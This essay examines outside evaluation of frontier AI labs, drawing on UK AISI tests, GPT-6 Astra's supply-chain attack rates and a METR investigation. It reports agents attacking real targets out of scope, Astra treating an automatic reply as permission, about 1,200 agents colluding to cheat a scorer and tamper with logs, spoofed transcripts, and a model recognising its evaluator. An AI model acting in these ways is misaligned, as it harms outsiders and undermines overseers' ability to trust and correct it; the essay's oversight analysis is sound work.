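For an outside evaluator, the size of a jump depends on the strongest model it has already tested, whichever lab built it. Suppose an evaluator had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro before Meta finished Muse Spark. Muse Spark was a large jump for Meta, but it would not have been a jump for the evaluator, which had already tested a stronger model. When OpenAI finished GPT-5.5 Pro, the evaluator would have faced a jump of 3.4 points, the same as OpenAI did.

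An evaluator can also compare labs by giving all their models the same test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how often models cheated in its hacking tests by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach their goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model tried to cheat in at least some runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If OpenAI had known only its own model's rate, it couldn't have told whether 12.6% was normal. Questioning the models was less reliable than watching them, because their answers often didn't acknowledge the cheating.

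The same kind of comparison can measure a lab's lag in one dangerous skill. UK AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. But UK AISI warned that the narrower gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

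To compare models, an evaluator has to give each one the same limit on computing power. AISI found that raising this limit changes both a model's measured ability and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

AISI also has a team that attacks the monitors AI companies use internally. This may be the most useful service for a lab that has just made a large jump, because the attackers can supply known faults to test its monitors. A team that has attacked monitors at several companies will also know which weaknesses recur.

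### One lab's accident becomes a test for another

UK AISI's best-known test of GPT-6 Astra grew out of an accident involving other models. AISI had given several models the same hacking challenge, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the challenge and acted against real people and organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its misuse filters. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

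The accident shows that an evaluator, like a lab, can lose control of a model. But it also gave AISI a fault to look for in other models. Someone who had studied only OpenAI's models would have seen two of the 19 actions.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that AISI then developed. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software the victim gets from somebody else. The researchers tested whether a model would attack outsiders this way when its task was only to solve a hacking challenge against a specified target.

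They had a language model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In most of them, the tested model started with a summary of earlier work on a difficult challenge. The summary said all previous attempts had failed and suggested some next steps, none of which was a supply-chain attack. The tested model also saw signs that it had internet access, but nothing in the test was connected to a real network. Another model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and people that the tested model dealt with.

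AISI therefore used one company's model to help test another's, something the companies have found hard to arrange between themselves. It could also read Astra's full chain of thought, which Anthropic's researchers could not do when they tested OpenAI's models in 2025.

GPT-6 Astra tried to plant harmful code in an outsider's software in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, although the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) notes that AISI tested Astra before its public release. AISI published the results on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

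OpenAI's own simulation of ordinary coding tasks had given the opposite result, with about half as many flags for Astra as for Sol. Both results could be right, because a model may behave better in everyday work and worse when stuck on a hard problem. A customer or regulator who had seen only OpenAI's figure would have missed the possibility of worse behavior when the model is stuck.

In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether a target was in scope, and it sometimes attacked after deciding that the target wasn't. It gave various justifications, for example that its attack was designed to be harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, or that no other route was left. In the ten scenarios where early tests had produced the most misbehaviour, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The software always replied with the same automatic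 message, which told Astra to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra acted against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

The 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often Astra would do this in normal use. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block such attacks, were off, and the model that wrote the scenarios had received guidance on which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour. Ten of the 100 scenarios were chosen because Astra had misbehaved in them, but this raised the overall rate only slightly. Astra acted against outsiders in about half of the runs in those ten scenarios, so the other 90 must have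 averaged about 27% or more.

Souly and colleagues consider the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed its surroundings were simulated and attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt. They think this may explain some of the attacks but still find the behaviour concerning. In some runs, Astra described the people it was dealing with as real, or decided to treat the effects of its actions as real.

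The comparison between models also mixes willingness with ability. Some runs ended because the model couldn't get past an intermediate obstacle before its budget ran out. A more capable model gets past more obstacles, so it would reach the last stage more often even if it were no more willing to attack. When a lab makes a sudden jump in capability, a bad habit that did little harm because the old model rarely succeeded can become dangerous in the new one without becoming more common.

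AISI concluded that earlier incidents are valuable for finding faults, but that a full assessment must also find failures no previous model has shown. It called this "an urgent and open technical question", and the leading lab needs an answer most.

### Investigators inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators can learn more about a lab's mistakes by working inside the lab. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the incident. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the start of their report, names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident.

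OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. Each agent ran in a separate sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it apart from the others, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, they had used the board to develop a way to cheat on any problem in the test. They then worked together for several days to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

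noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives further figures. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked.

This differs from OpenAI's first explanation, that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The difference affects what a lab should fix. If agents are trying to get the answers, the lab can store the answers somewhere safer. If they are trying to satisfy a scorer by any means available, the lab has to look at how it trained them to pursue scores, because hiding the answers would leave that habit in place.

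The investigation also showed the risk of relying on a lab's records. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. An evaluator given only transcripts would have to work out which ones to believe, which would be much easier if it could also check them against the lab's other systems.

The three investigators could examine only part of what had happened. Even if all three had worked all six days, each would have had to read about 3,900 messages a day to get through the whole board. They worked without pay, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* still criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that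 the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates a US plane crash.

METR published the report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days after the report, so the findings came in time to inform decisions about a new model. To make such work routine, METR proposes that companies log every incident in which an agent misbehaves, and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the investigation. METR's own risk report had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. An investigator who saw several of these incidents could find out whether the same training practice had caused accidents at different labs.

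### Evaluators' tests can fail too

In December 2026, AISI reported that a model had beaten its hardest hacking test on the first attempt. AISI had spent five months building the test, a simulated company network with strong defences called Zero Energy, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, so the test went from too hard to too easy between one OpenAI model and the next.

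A model that succeeds twelve times out of twelve probably has a true success rate above 78%, since a model with a 78% rate would do this well only about 5% of the time. The result doesn't set an upper limit on the model's ability. AISI said the models' abilities probably exceed what it had reported.

When two models succeed on every attempt, evaluators can still compare them by time and cost. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median run took the newer GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These measures would not have shown the earlier change, because a model that never succeeds has no completion time.

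The test also had faults. A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Some standard protections were off for technical reasons, and no defenders were present to respond to an intruder. Sol failed on the range as well, so the mistake probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the models, but it makes the absolute result less impressive. An outside evaluator can build a bad test as easily as a lab can, but publishing enough detail helps others notice the faults.

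Different evaluators can fill gaps in one another's tests. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, still has tasks that are too hard for GPT-6 Astra. The table shows success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard problems than on the easy ones, so these labels are only a rough guide to how hard a problem is for a model. The Elite problems leave room to measure a stronger model, but two scores of zero don't show whether Astra is close to solving its first one.

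Models may also recognize the evaluator. AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform and took some precautions to hide the location from the agent. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a partial timeline of AISI's research. A deceptive model that could recognize AISI might behave well in its tests and differently at the lab. Using several evaluators wouldn't help much if the model could recognize them all.

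The leading lab faces a harder version of these problems. None of the models AISI had tested from other developers was stronger than OpenAI's, so AISI could not try Zero Energy on a stronger model. Both the evaluator and the leading lab have to guess how hard the next test should be. A lab that later catches up with OpenAI will be better off, because AISI now knows that Zero Energy is too easy for such models and can start with a harder test.

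### Late, partial or no access

To keep this advantage, an evaluator needs access to the strongest models. In September 2026, AISI lacked access to several of them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, the first time it had left AISI out of such testing. Anthropic said that no organization outside the United States had access to the model, though similar American bodies did.

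Later that month, according to Politico's unnamed sources, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. ITPro asked both companies to confirm the report but had received no reply by publication.

When an outside evaluator misses a model, it sees a larger jump to the next one it tests. Suppose AISI tests a model that scores 160, misses one that scores 165, and then tests one that scores 167. It sees a jump of 7 points instead of 2. The lab that built the missed model may share its own results, but AISI would have to trust tests it didn't run. If countries keep their companies' best models to themselves, each country's evaluator will be able to track progress closely only among the models it is allowed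 to test.

AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's statement that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model has stricter safeguards against hacking. But the findings on Zero Energy came out two weeks after the release. OpenAI may have known them earlier, while the companies whose networks were at risk learned of them only when the model was on the market.

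Even a test that finishes before public release can come too late. OpenAI was already running GPT-6 Astra internally in August, and the company itself runs the alignment evaluation that can block internal use. An outside evaluator who arrives just before launch can't undo what the model has already done during that use.

### What would reach a model before internal use?

Some people who run AI labs have asked for stronger outside checks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei complains that politics moves far too slowly for AI. Anthropic had supported transparency bills in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei no longer thinks such bills are enough, and that he cites Mythos Preview's effect on cybersecurity as evidence.

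Transparency helps other labs and the public learn what a developer has found. But after a sudden jump in capability, a lab's own tools may no longer be adequate to assess its new model. The lab may then have little to disclose, because it doesn't yet know what is wrong with the model and somebody still has to run better tests to find out.

Amodei therefore called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three risks. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration has aircraft inspected before they go into service.

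The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an AI lab can use a model before releasing it, for example to write the code for the next one. A manufacturer gets little use from an airliner that hasn't passed inspection, since it can't carry passengers. A rule that required testing only before release would miss the internal use that matters most for a sharp left turn. To cover that use, the rule would have to apply when a lab first gives a model real work or access to important systems.

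Evaluators who work inside a lab could investigate a problem while it is still small, instead of reconstructing it six weeks later, by testing checkpoints during training and talking to staff. In September, Amodei proposed such embedded evaluators in another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit them. How much they add will depend on the terms they work under. An evaluator who can't see the model's reasoning, publish findings or delay the model's use would have little power over a lab in a hurry.

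Evaluators who work inside one lab could also lose their view of the others. One proposal would bar them from working at two labs at once, so an evaluator at a lab that is catching up might never have seen a model as strong as that lab's new one. The rule could instead apply only to individuals, while their organization publishes the tests they develop and sends experienced people to whichever lab is about to make a large jump. The lab would still have to warn the organization about the jump before it starts using the new model.
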